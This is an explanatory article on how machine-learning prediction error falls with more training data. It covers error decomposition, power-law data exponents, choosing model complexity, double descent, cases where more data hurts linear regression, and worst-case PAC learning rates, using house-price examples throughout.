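# How prediction error falls with more training data, and why the rate differs between tasks

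## What a learning curve measures

A learning curve shows how a machine-learning model's prediction error falls as the number of training examples grows. Engineers use learning curves to decide whether more data are worth the cost, to choose between methods, and to predict the results of a large training run from small ones. Doubling the data halves the error on some tasks, while on others the same improvement takes thousands of times more data. Much of learning theory is an attempt to explain this difference.

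*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) traces the learning curve to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 counted how many repetitions a person needs to memorise increasingly long lists of syllables. Ebbinghaus tested recall of the syllables the person had practised, whereas a learning curve in machine learning records performance on cases that were not in the training set. It therefore measures generalisation, and memorising the training examples does not improve it.

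### The basic terms

Suppose we want to predict a house's sale price from recorded inputs such as floor area, number of bedrooms, postcode and year of construction. A training set consists of n past sales, each with its inputs and price. The standard theory assumes that these sales are drawn independently from the same source as future cases. A learning algorithm turns the training set into a predictor. The simplest method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses, from a class of candidate formulas, the one with the smallest average error on the training data.

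A loss is a rule for scoring a single prediction. For prices, it is usually the squared difference between the predicted and actual price. Two losses are common for questions with a fixed set of answers. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the classification error. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, so it also penalises misplaced confidence. Test error is the average loss on new cases. Researchers can't measure it on all future house sales, so they estimate it on past sales that they kept out of the training set.

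Test error depends partly on which examples happen to be in the training set, so the learning curve shows the expected test error over all training sets of size n. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of measured curves, approximates this expectation by repeating each measurement on 25 random splits of the data and averaging the results.

The term "learning curve" is also used for other plots. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) distinguishes curves over the number of examples, curves over the number of training steps, and curves over resources in general (model size, data and computation together). If a network trains on 10,000 sales, a plot of its error after each pass through them is a training curve, because the number of sales stays fixed. The error falls along that curve because of further computation on the same data. The curve can flatten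 out completely even when the learning curve over n would still fall substantially with more data.

"Learning rate" also has two meanings. In most writing on neural networks, it means the step size of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters a little at a time to reduce its training error. The learning rate of a task is the speed at which error falls as n grows. Engineers choose the step size, but they have to measure a task's learning rate or try to derive it.

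### Where the error comes from

The error of a trained model has several sources, and more data act on only some of them. The usual accounting is a sum:

total error = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Irreducible error is the error that even the best possible predictor makes, because the inputs do not fully determine the answer. Two houses with identical records can sell for different prices because one had two keen bidders and the other had a damp cellar. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the average price of all houses with those records, and the irreducible error is the variance around that average.

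The size of that spread depends on which inputs the model receives. The American property site Zillow publishes automatic valuations for 116 million homes, and in July 2025 their median error was 7.01% for homes off the market and 1.83% for homes on it. When a home goes up for sale, the model gains the listing data, which are strong predictors of the eventual price. Some of the gap may have other causes, since homes on the market are not a random sample of all homes. But more past sales with the old inputs would be very unlikely to reduce the error as much. The "irreducible" error is what remains with a given set of inputs however many examples are added, and a new input can lower it.

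Approximation error is the extra error of the best predictor in the chosen class compared with the best possible predictor. Suppose the class contains only formulas that predict a property's price as a fixed sum plus an amount per square metre. If a square metre costs three times as much by the river as by the motorway, no formula in the class will fit both places, and training on every sale in the country would not reduce the approximation error.

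Estimation error comes from choosing the predictor using finite data. With 50 sales, the fitted price per square metre depends a good deal on which houses happened to sell, but with 50,000 it hardly does. A richer class of predictors, such as one with a separate price for every street, has less approximation error but more estimation error. This tradeoff determines how complex a model should be for a given n.

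Optimisation error arises when training stops short of the best fit in the class. It is zero for a two-number formula, since a computer finds the best fit exactly, but it may not be zero for a large neural network. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, added this term to the older sum and pointed out that leaving some optimisation error can be worthwhile. When computing time rather than data limits training, a rough fit to many examples may predict better than an exact fit to few.

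Authors measure this last part, the optimisation error, in different ways. Bottou and Bousquet define it as the error on new cases of the predictor that training returns, minus that of the exact best fit to the training data. The sum then holds exactly, but the term can be negative, because a fit that stops early sometimes generalises better. In their review, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead use the difference in error on the training data. This term is never negative, but the sum then gives only an upper limit on the error. They also note that theoretical work often sets optimisation error to zero by assuming that training finds the exact best fit.

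"Excess error" commonly means error above some benchmark, but the benchmark varies. Excess error includes approximation error when the benchmark is the best possible predictor, but not when it is the best predictor in the class.

### The power law and its three stretches

A single formula describes a great many measured curves, at least over part of their length:

error(n) = E + B·n^(−β)

E is the floor that the curve approaches. B sets the size of the reducible error, the part above the floor, and the data exponent β sets how fast that part falls. β is positive here, though some papers include the minus sign in the exponent and report −0.3 where others report 0.3. The formula also applies outside deep learning. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, a 2026 benchmark study, fitted it to spreadsheet-like tasks using 11,536 training runs by 127 graduate students.

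If the class of models stays the same while n grows, the curve levels off at the irreducible error plus the approximation error, so E includes both. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained speech recognisers of several sizes on the same recordings. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The smaller network had reached the lowest error it could achieve, which was well above the task's irreducible error. If the model instead grows with the data, approximation error also shrinks, and its decline becomes part of the term B·n^(−β).

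A pure power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Taking logarithms of the reducible part of the error gives log(error − E) = log B − β·log n, a line with slope −β. When the total error is plotted instead, the slope at any point is −β times the share of the error that is still reducible, so the curve flattens as the error approaches the floor E.

Because of the bend, the slope of the raw line can be far from the exponent. Suppose the average error of a house-price model is 5% + 100%·n^(−0.5). At 100 sales the error is 15%, of which 10 points are reducible. At 10,000 sales it is 6%, of which one point is reducible, and the slope of the raw line there is 0.5 × 1/6, or about 0.08. If we used that slope as the exponent, we would conclude that halving the reducible error takes about 4,000 times as much data, when it actually takes four times as much. We therefore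 have to subtract E first, as Zhao and Ren (2026) do in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*. Since we don't know E in advance, we have to estimate it in the same fit as B and β, so an error in the estimate of E also causes an error in the exponent.

Even with the right floor, the formula covers only part of a typical curve, which Hestness and colleagues divide into three stretches. In the first, the model has too few examples to do better than guess. From five sales, it can do little more than predict the average price. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, their networks stayed near the 99.9% error rate of random guessing until they had roughly 25 images per category. In the second stretch, error follows a power law, and each new example improves predictions on unseen cases. The third is the floor. Mislabelled examples, such as a sale between relatives at a token price,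 also contribute to it. Hestness and colleagues reached the floor only on toy problems, because none of their real applications had enough data.

Not every curve follows this pattern. Yan and colleagues call a curve well-behaved if it never rises and its gains shrink steadily as n grows. They found significant violations in about 14% of the curves in their database, which covers 265 classification datasets. On some datasets, the error rises to a peak before it falls again, and on a few it rises with more data and never comes back down. The share of curves with violations depends heavily on the method. It was 1.5% for decision trees and nearly 38% for linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical classifier. Most of these datasets are far smaller than those used in deep learning. Viering and Loog reviewed decades of work and concluded that no single formula fits all learning curves.

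### What more data buy

In the power-law region, the factor by which the training set must grow to cut the reducible error by a given proportion depends only on β. To halve the error, the training set must grow by a factor k such that B·(kn)^(−β) is half of B·n^(−β). B and n cancel, leaving k^β = 2, or k = 2^(1/β).

| Data exponent β | Reducible error left after doubling the data | Data needed to halve the reducible error |
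|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 71% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 81% | about 10 times |
| 0.1 | 93% | about 1,000 times |
| 0.07 | 95% | about 20,000 times |

Hestness and colleagues measured exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 across translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Halving the reducible error takes about 7 times as much data at β = 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much at β = 0.07. Even the small drop from β = 0.1 to β = 0.07 multiplies the data needed for a halving by about twenty. These factors compound with each further halving, so at β = 0.1, cutting the reducible error to a quarter takes about a million times as much data.

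On this stretch of the curve, multiplying the data by a given factor always cuts the reducible error by the same proportion, so the absolute gain shrinks as the data grows. In the house-price example, going from 100 sales to 400 halves the reducible part and lowers the average error from 15% to 10%. Going from 10,000 to 40,000 also halves the reducible part, but lowers the average error only from 6% to 5.5%. The second step requires a hundred times as many new sales and reduces the error by a tenth as much.

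A better method that halves B without changing β reduces error as much as multiplying the training data by 2^(1/β). When β is 0.5, that means four times the data, and collecting it may be simpler than improving the method. When β is 0.1, it means about a thousand times the data, and improving the method will often be the only practical option.

### The exponent depends on the loss

The exponent β depends on how error is scored as well as on the task. For example, the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin is an estimate of the coin's bias. The expected squared error of that estimate is proportional to 1/n, so β is 1 and doubling the tosses halves the squared error. For the same coin and the same estimate, the typical size of the error is proportional to 1/√n, so β is 0.5 and halving the error takes four times as many tosses. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) analyzes the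 same counting model for a vocabulary of many symbols and finds that cross-entropy above its floor falls as 1/n, like the squared error.

*Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) tested neural networks that stand in for compute-intensive physics calculations and found this factor of two, with slopes roughly half as steep for absolute error as for mean squared error. The targets there are exact numbers without noise. House prices are noisy, so the rule doesn't always hold for them. If the mean squared error is E + δ, where E is the floor and δ is the reducible part, its square root exceeds √E by about δ/(2√E) when δ is small. This excess is proportional to δ, so near the floor the root approaches its limit as fast as the squared error does. The exponent halves only while δ is much larger than E, or when one measures the distance to the best predictor instead of to the noisy prices.

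Classification error and cross-entropy are related more loosely. If a house has a 70% chance of selling within a month, a model that puts the chance at 60% already gives the best yes-or-no answer, so its classification error on such houses cannot improve. Its cross-entropy can still improve until its estimate reaches 70%. More data may therefore lower cross-entropy without changing classification error.

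Theory links the two measures, but only loosely and in one direction. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) proves that excess classification error is at most a constant times the square root of excess logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes. If excess logistic loss falls with exponent β, this guarantees an exponent of only β/2 for excess classification error, though the actual exponent can be larger. In the simplified classifier that *Metric-Dependent Scaling Laws for Sketched Multiclass Softmax Regression* (2026) analyses, both measures fall at the same rate. The share of cases on which the learned rule and the true rule give different answers falls with half that exponent, because the rules can disagree on many cases where the classes are almost equally likely without losing much accuracy.

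Hestness and colleagues scored the same kind of network on real images from ImageNet in three ways. The exponent was 0.309 for the share of images where the model's first choice was wrong, 0.488 for the share where the right category was missing from its first five choices, and 0.35 for cross-entropy. Halving the error takes about nine times the data by the first measure and about four times by the second. They caution against comparing the cross-entropy figure directly with the other two, because its range is different. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (2026) notes that classification error is closer to what people want from an image recognition system. Saying that error falls faster on one task than on another means little unless both exponents refer to the same loss, or to losses with a known relation.

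### Kinds of evidence

Claims about β rest on several kinds of evidence. A theorem is certain only under its assumptions, and many of the best-known ones are guarantees for the worst possible data source. Viering and Loog stress that this worst source may be a different one at every n, so the curve for any actual source can fall much faster than the guarantee. Simplified models with an exact solution derive the whole curve from a cause, such as how rare the rare cases are. But Novikov shows that quite different causes produce curves of the same shape, so matching a measured curve does not establish that a model has the right cause. Measured curves give β for particular models on particular data, and anything beyond the range of n tested is extrapolation. To find out what determines β, researchers run controlled experiments that change one thing, such as the structure of the data, and hold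 the rest fixed, usually at a modest scale or on artificial data. Field observation of deployed systems comes closest to showing a business whether more data improved its product, but it is the hardest evidence to interpret because the data, the model and the users tend to change at the same time.

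## Choosing model complexity for a fixed number of examples

A richer class of predictors has less approximation error but more estimation error, so the best class for a given n balances the two. More examples reduce the estimation error of every class but not its approximation error, so the best class becomes richer as n grows.

### A worked example with bins

Suppose we predict a house's price only from its position x along a road, where x runs from 0 at the motorway to 1 at the river and houses are spread evenly. The average price rises steadily towards the river, so in suitable units the function to learn is f(x) = x. Individual prices vary around that average with variance 1. Their standard deviation is therefore as large as the difference in average price between the two ends of the road, so we can learn very little about f from a handful of sales.

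Our method doesn't assume a straight line. It cuts the road into m equal bins and predicts, for any house, the average price of the training sales in its bin. The best constant prediction for a bin is the value of f at its midpoint. Within the bin, f varies evenly over a range of 1/m, and the variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, so the approximation error is 1/(12m²). Each bin holds about n/m sales, and the average of that many noisy prices has variance m/n, which is the estimation error. The excess error over the best possible predictor is then

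excess error ≈ 1/(12m²) + m/n

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives 1/(6m³) = 1/n, or m³ = n/6. With 6,000 sales the best number of bins is 10, and with 6,000,000 it is 100.

| Number of bins m | Excess error with 6,000 sales | Excess error with 6,000,000 sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0835 | 0.0833 |
| 5 | 0.0042 | 0.0033 |
| 10 | **0.0025** | 0.000835 |
| 20 | 0.0035 | 0.00021 |
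| 100 | 0.0167 | **0.000025** |

A thousand times more data cuts the error by a factor of 100 if we raise m from 10 to 100. If we keep m at 10, the error falls only by a factor of three, to 0.000835. Of that, 0.00083 is approximation error, which would remain even with infinitely many sales. The small speech recogniser that stopped improving after 170 hours of audio had probably reached the same kind of limit.

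Substituting the best m into the formula gives an excess error of about 0.83·n^(−2/3), so the data exponent β is 2/3 and halving the error takes 2.8 times as much data. The choice of m does not have to be exact. With 6,000 sales, using twice the best number of bins raises the error by about 40%, and using half raises it by about 70%.

The kind of model class matters as well as its size. If we had fitted a straight line, which has two unknown numbers, the approximation error would be zero and the estimation error would be about 2/n, or 0.00033 with 6,000 sales, so β would be 1. The bins have a larger error because they don't assume a line, but they would also work if prices dipped in the middle of the road.

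### The general balance

The same calculation works for functions of several inputs. Let d be the number of inputs and s the smoothness of the function, roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. If we cut the range of every input into equal parts, we get M cells, each of width M^(−1/d). In each cell we fit a polynomial of degree below s (a constant if s is 1). The polynomial misses the function by about the cell width to the power s, so the squared error is about M^(−2s/d). The number of coefficients to estimate is proportional to M, so the estimation error is about M/n. Constants affect B but not β, so we can ignore them and set the two terms equal:

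M^(−2s/d) = M/n, so M = n^(d/(2s+d)) and total excess error ≈ n^(−2s/(2s+d))

The bin example has s = 1 and d = 1, which gives M of order n^(1/3) and an error of order n^(−2/3). *Lecture 7*, from a University of Washington course on nonparametric regression, derives the same two rates for bin averages. A straight line is much smoother than s = 1 requires, but fitting a constant in each bin can't use the extra smoothness.

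| Smoothness s | Inputs d | Data exponent β | Best M grows as | Data needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | n^0.33 | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | n^0.20 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 10 | 0.29 | n^0.71 | 11 times |
| 1 | 10 | 0.17 | n^0.83 | 64 times |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 | n^0.98 | about 2 quadrillion times |

Only the ratio s/d affects β, so a function of ten inputs with s = 10 is as easy, by this measure, as a function of one input with s = 1. The best M grows as n^(1−β). On a task with a small exponent, then, the model has to grow almost in proportion to the data just to keep up the slow decline. (Developers of large language models face a related choice, since a larger model also takes more computing time that they could have spent on more data.)

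This derivation covers only one method, so it doesn't rule out a better one. But for functions with s = 1 and a single input, Kandasamy, Xiong and Zhao (2023) show in *Lecture 14* that no method can improve on n^(−2/3) for every such function, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Choosing complexity without knowing the smoothness

In the bin example we found the best m because we knew f and the noise. With real house prices we know neither, and we can't choose m by minimizing the training error instead. The expected training error with m bins is about 1 + 1/(12m²) − m/n, where the last term arises because each bin average partly fits the noise in its own sales. Both terms that depend on m fall as m rises, so minimizing the training error would always lead us to use more bins. With 6,000 sales, going from 10 bins to 100 lowers the training error from 0.999 to 0.983 but raises the test error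 from 1.003 to 1.017.

The most direct remedy is to set some examples aside as validation data, train every candidate on the rest, and choose the one with the lowest validation error. For classification error, if we compare K candidates on v validation examples, then with 95% probability the chosen one is within 2·√(ln(40K)/(2v)) of the best of them. With 10,000 validation examples, that is 4.1 percentage points for 100 candidates and 5.1 for 10,000. Trying many more settings therefore weakens the guarantee only slightly. However, the chosen candidate's validation error tends to be lower than its true error, so an unbiased estimate requires a third set of data.

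Four percentage points would be far too coarse for the bins, where the whole excess error is 0.0025. A sharper theorem for squared error with bounded outcomes shows that the excess error of the chosen candidate is at most a constant times that of the best one, plus a term of order (log K)/v. If we set aside a fixed share of the data for validation, this extra term shrinks almost as fast as 1/n, which is much faster than n^(−2/3). Validation therefore achieves the same exponent as the best m, even if we don't know s. However, B is larger, partly because the candidates train on fewer examples.

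Cross-validation wastes less data. Tenfold cross-validation splits the examples into ten parts, trains ten times with a different part left out, and averages the errors on the parts left out. For any one candidate, this average is an unbiased estimate of its expected error at 0.9n examples. Using 0.9n instead of n hardly matters here, since the best number of bins for 5,400 sales is 9.7. Guarantees for the candidate that cross-validation selects are harder to prove, because the ten training sets overlap and their errors are not independent, but they exist for particular methods, including bin averages. Cross-validation also takes ten times the computation, which rules it out for very large models.

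Other methods use all the data for training and add a penalty to the training error. For the bins, the expected gap between test and training error is 2m/n, so the penalty is 2m/n. This is Mallows's criterion when the noise variance is 1. It gives an unbiased estimate of the error on new outcomes at the same inputs if the fit is linear in the outcomes and we know the noise variance. Akaike's criterion extends the idea to likelihoods, where it holds approximately for large n. Under further conditions, when no candidate is exactly right, both criteria select a model that predicts about as well as the best candidate for large n. Schwarz's criterion replaces the 2 with log n. If the true model is among a fixed list of candidates, the probability that Schwarz's criterion selects the smallest correct one approaches 1 as n grows, but if none is correct, the heavier penalty may lead to a model that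 is too simple.

Structural risk minimisation, which Bousquet sets out in *Statistical Learning Theory*, makes weaker assumptions. We take a sequence of increasingly rich classes, find the best fit in each by ERM, and add a penalty to its training error large enough to cover the gap between training and test error for every predictor in the class at once. We then choose the predictor with the smallest total. With high probability, its test error is no greater than the best error in each class plus about twice that class's penalty. This holds for any data source, but because the penalties have to cover the worst source, they are usually much too large for ordinary ones and favour classes that are too simple. Practitioners mostly use validation data to choose the class instead.

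### Error can fall again after an exact fit

Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well. This conflicts with the account so far, in which test error should fall and then rise as the model grows, and a model large enough to fit its noisy training data exactly should predict badly. In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019) proposed a single curve to cover both cases, which they called double descent.

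Their clearest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that training amounts to linear regression on N random features. As N increased, test error first fell and then rose, following the usual U-shaped curve, to a sharp peak at N = 10,000. At that point the model has just enough features to fit every image, and its classifications were no better than guesses. Beyond the peak, error fell again and eventually dropped below its earlier minimum. It was lowest in the limit of infinitely many features.

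Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to which of the possible exact fits the training procedure produces. At the peak in test error there is only one exact fit, and it has to bend sharply to pass through every point. With more features there are many exact fits, and the procedure produces the one with the smallest coefficients. Each added feature allows more exact fits, so those coefficients get smaller and, on these data, the fit gets smoother. They measured the size of the coefficients and found that it peaked and fell together with the test error.

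The position of the peak depends on more than the number of parameters. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, define a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. Longer training raises this number, while wrong labels lower it because they are harder to fit. In their experiments with image and translation networks, the peak appeared where effective complexity was close to n, and it was most pronounced when they corrupted some of the labels. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, networks trained on clean labels showed only a plateau.

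If test error peaks where model complexity matches n, adding examples moves the peak towards larger models, and a model that was well past the peak can end up on it. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found that translation networks of certain sizes did worse with 18,000 training examples than with 4,000. On CIFAR-10, four times as much data brought no improvement for a range of intermediate sizes, though smaller and larger networks did benefit.

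### How more data can hurt a linear regression

In linear regression we can follow the effect step by step. Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, takes d independent inputs of equal variance and an outcome that is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance σ². The squared weights add up to 1. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero, and when many weightings fit the data exactly it arrives at the smallest. For large d, the expected excess error over the best possible predictor is about

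(1 − n/d) + σ²·n/(d − n) when n < d

σ²·d/(n − d) when n > d

With d = 1,000 and σ = 0.1, each example reveals the true weights along one new direction out of 1,000, so it lowers the first term by 0.001. The second term comes from fitting noise. When n is close to d, only a small component of a new example lies outside the directions fixed by earlier examples. To match the new outcome exactly, including its noise and the errors already in the other weights, the regression has to put a large weight on that small component. The noise term therefore grows with each example by about (σ² + its current value)/(d − n). At n = 500 this increase is 0.00004, far less than the 0.001 reduction in the first term. The two changes are equal at n = 900, and at n = 990 each further example adds 0.1 to the noise term.

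| Training examples n | Excess error, no regularisation | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 990 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,010 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1,100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

With 990 examples, the unregularised regression does no better than always predicting zero, which requires no data. Once n exceeds d, an exact fit is no longer possible, the regression averages over the noise, and the error falls quickly. By about 1,050 examples, the error is back to its level at 900. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) confirms the rise with theorems about the distribution of the error. The same mechanism probably explains some of the badly behaved curves that Yan and colleagues found for linear discriminant analysis, which also inverts a matrix estimated from the data.

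### What regularisation does to the peak

The last column of the table uses ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the training error. This penalty discourages large weights on small components, so the regression fits less of the noise. In this setting the best λ is dσ² divided by the sum of the squared true weights (10 in the example), for any n.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, prove that with the best ridge penalty λ, expected error never rises as examples are added. The theorem covers every n, every d and every set of true weights, but only for normally distributed inputs that are independent and have equal variance. The same holds for any λ above the best value. They prove a similar result for model size in a related setting, and in their experiments tuning the penalty also removed the error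 peak in convolutional networks. However, they construct a case, with differently distributed inputs and a noise level that depends on those inputs, where error rises with more data even under the best ridge penalty.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to a penalty. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues never saw more data hurt when they stopped each network at its best point, though in one case, with clean labels, error still peaked as model size grew. So more data does temporary harm mostly when nobody has adjusted the model's complexity to the new n, and the classical remedy of tuning on validation data largely prevents it. A learning curve for one fixed, unregularised model may therefore contain a peak that has little to do with the task.

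### When fitting the noise does little harm

Some models fit noisy labels exactly, with no regularisation penalty, and still predict almost as well as possible, which researchers call benign overfitting. Belkin and colleagues cite such results for neural networks and kernel machines, even with high levels of label noise. Regularisation therefore does not fully explain why complex models can predict well.

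The linear formulas show part of what benign overfitting requires. With many more inputs (d) than examples (n), the noise term σ²·n/(d − n) is small because the noise is spread over many spare directions. But if all directions are alike, the signal is spread thinly too, and the first term stays close to 1. Overfitting is benign when a few strong directions carry the signal and a huge number of weak ones absorb the noise. With 1,000 examples and a million equally weak directions, the absorbed noise adds only about a thousandth of the noise variance to the test error. The weak directions act on the strong ones like a built-in ridge penalty. Whether a real dataset has this structure has to be tested, and fitting noisy data exactly can still be harmful, as the peak in test error near d = n shows.

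### Parameter count as a measure of complexity

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that the second descent does not contradict the U-shaped error curve, at least outside deep learning, because the horizontal axis of the plots combines two ways of adding parameters. In the decision-tree experiment of Belkin and colleagues, the parameter count first rises because a single tree gets more leaves. Once the tree can grow no further, the count rises because the model averages over more trees. More leaves can cause overfitting, while more trees mostly smooth the predictions. Curth and colleagues varied each separately and found no second descent in either case. By switching from adding leaves to adding trees earlier, they could move the peak or remove it.

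A similar but less obvious change happens in linear regression when the number of features, d, exceeds the number of examples, n. The smallest-norm exact fit is then equivalent to an ordinary regression on n combinations of the features, which are chosen without using the outcomes. Adding more features improves these combinations, but the number of fitted coefficients stays at n.

Curth and colleagues propose counting effective parameters instead. In all these methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The effective number of parameters is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over new cases. With m bins, each prediction gives weight m/n to each of the n/m sales in its bin, so the sum of squares is m/n and the effective number is m, the number of bins. Multiplying the effective number by σ²/n gives the error due to noise, which is the estimation term M/n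 from before.

For 1,000 examples and inputs like those in Nakkiran's regression, a model with 100 inputs has about 111 effective parameters, one with 1,100 inputs has about 10,000, and one with 10,000 inputs has about 111. The largest model is therefore as insensitive to noise as the smallest. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters for trees, boosting and regression, the double-descent curves became U-shaped. The tradeoff between approximation and estimation error still holds, but M has to measure how strongly predictions react to noise, and the parameter count does that only while the model is too small to fit the data exactly.

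This is less settled for deep networks. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extends the measure to neural networks on CIFAR-10 and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions for new images. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) instead uses effective dimensionality, which counts the directions in parameter space that the data determine. It reports that this measure tracks test error among models that fit their training data. Curth and colleagues object that effective dimensionality can't explain the peak in linear regression, where it does not fall once the parameters outnumber the examples. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) says that it does.

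An experiment in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) supports the view that size alone is not the cause. Cheng and Spiegel gave CIFAR-10 images entirely random labels, so the best possible prediction is 10% for each category, with a cross-entropy of 2.30. Near the peak, ordinarily trained networks averaged 8.66 because they assigned high probabilities to wrong categories. Averaging the predictions of many networks of the same size, sampled with a method that approximates Bayesian inference, gave a cross-entropy of 2.30. The networks had the same number of parameters in both cases, and the higher cross-entropy came from relying on a single exact fit.

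*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or large image models. It suggests early stopping and the regularising effect of stochastic gradient descent as possible reasons.

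## Proved rates for classification in the worst case

The rates for bins and cells assumed a smooth function. Other guarantees hold for every data source, however irregular. For yes-or-no questions, theorists have found the best such guarantee up to constant factors, completing the work in 2026.

The proofs use the probably approximately correct (PAC) learning framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. We fix a class of rules in advance, such as all rules of the form "a house sells within a month if its price is below t". A learning method must then use n examples to return a rule whose error is at most ε ("approximately correct") with probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"). The δ allows for unlucky training sets. In the realizable case, some rule in the class is right about every house, and the guarantee must hold for any such rule and any mix of houses. In the agnostic case, the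 labels can be anything, and ε limits how far the returned rule's error can exceed that of the best rule in the class.

The proved rates depend on the richness of the class, measured by its VC dimension, d_VC, which is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. Price thresholds have d_VC = 1, because no threshold predicts a slow sale for the cheaper of two houses and a quick sale for the more expensive one. Rules that split a map with a straight line have d_VC = 3. They can split three houses in every way if the houses aren't in a row, but with four houses at the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. Linear rules with nine inputs have d_VC = 10.

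For a fixed δ, the best possible guarantees are of the order

realizable case: error ≈ d_VC/n

agnostic case: excess error ≈ √(d_VC/n)

The data exponent β is therefore 1 in the realizable case and 1/2 in the agnostic case. A larger d_VC raises the curve without changing β. With d_VC = 10, an error of 0.01 takes on the order of 1,000 examples in the realizable case and 100,000 in the agnostic case, ignoring constants. Halving the error to 0.005 takes 2,000 and 400,000. Increasing the certainty takes fewer extra examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) gives the required numbers of examples as (d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε and (d_VC + log(1/δ))/ε², so going from 99% to 99.99% certainty adds only 4.6 to the numerator.

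### Why noise changes the exponent

With clean labels, a single mistake is enough to discard a rule. A rule with error ε gets one random example right with probability 1 − ε, and n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.01, that is 37% after 100 examples and 0.004% after 1,000, so a rule with error ε usually makes a mistake within about 1/ε examples. In a class of K rules, the chance that any rule with error ε or more gets all n examples right is at most K·(1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01 and K = 1,024, the number of possible labelings of ten points, this bound drops below 1% at about 1,150 examples.

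With noisy labels, even the best rule makes mistakes, so we have to compare error rates. Suppose two rules have errors of 30% and 31% and disagree on 20% of houses, with exactly one of them right each time they disagree. The difference between their training errors on n examples is 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about √(0.2/n). With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.014, and the worse rule looks better about a quarter of the time. With 100,000, it is 0.0014, and the worse rule practically never looks better. In general, if the rules disagree on a share p of cases, the standard deviation is about √(p/n). For this to be smaller than a gap of ε between their error rates, n must exceed p/ε². If p stays the same, halving ε therefore takes four times the data.

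### Sources on which no method does better

We can also build data sources that are hard for every method. Let d_VC be 10 and suppose there are ten types of house, which the rules can label in every possible way. One type is very common, and the other nine each have probability 1/n. A given rare type is missing from the training set with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37%, in which case the method can only guess its label. Averaged over the possible labels, the method's expected error is at least 9 × (1/n) × 0.37 × ½, or about 1.7/n. This source depends on n, since the rare types must become rarer as the training set grows. If we instead fix the probability of each rare type at 1/1,000, the expected error from missing types is 0.0000002 after 10,000 examples, so on any fixed source of this kind the error eventually falls much faster than 1/n.

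For the agnostic case, suppose the ten types are equally common and each sells quickly with a probability of either 50.5% or 49.5%. With 100,000 examples, there are about 10,000 of each type, and the observed share of quick sales for each type has a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The majority among the examples is therefore wrong about 16% of the time. Each wrong answer raises the error rate for that type by one percentage point, so the excess error averages 0.16 points. With four times the data, probabilities half as far from 50% would be just as hard to tell apart, so the guarantee improves only by a factor of two.

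### The logarithm that ERM loses

Most classes contain infinitely many rules, so we can't count them. But a class with VC dimension d_VC can label n points in at most about (e·n/d_VC)^d_VC different ways, far fewer than 2^n when n is large. With that number as K, the argument for clean labels guarantees an error of order d_VC·ln(n/d_VC)/n for any rule that fits the data. For decades, nobody knew whether a better method could remove the logarithm.

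The worst-case bound for ERM itself needs the logarithm, as an example shows. There are 1,000 equally common house types, and each rule in the class predicts a quick sale for all but at most ten of them, so d_VC is 10. If every type sells quickly, a rule that wrongly lists ten exceptions still fits the data as long as those ten types are missing from the training set. About 1,000·e^(−n/1,000) types are missing after n examples, and this number doesn't fall to ten until n is about 4,600. Up to that point, ERM can return a rule with an error of 1%.

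A method that chose the one with the fewest exceptions among the rules that fit the training data would make no mistakes here. But *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) points out that for some classes, every method that must return a rule from the class loses the same logarithmic factor. A method can avoid this loss only if it can return a rule from outside the class, even though the true rule is inside it.

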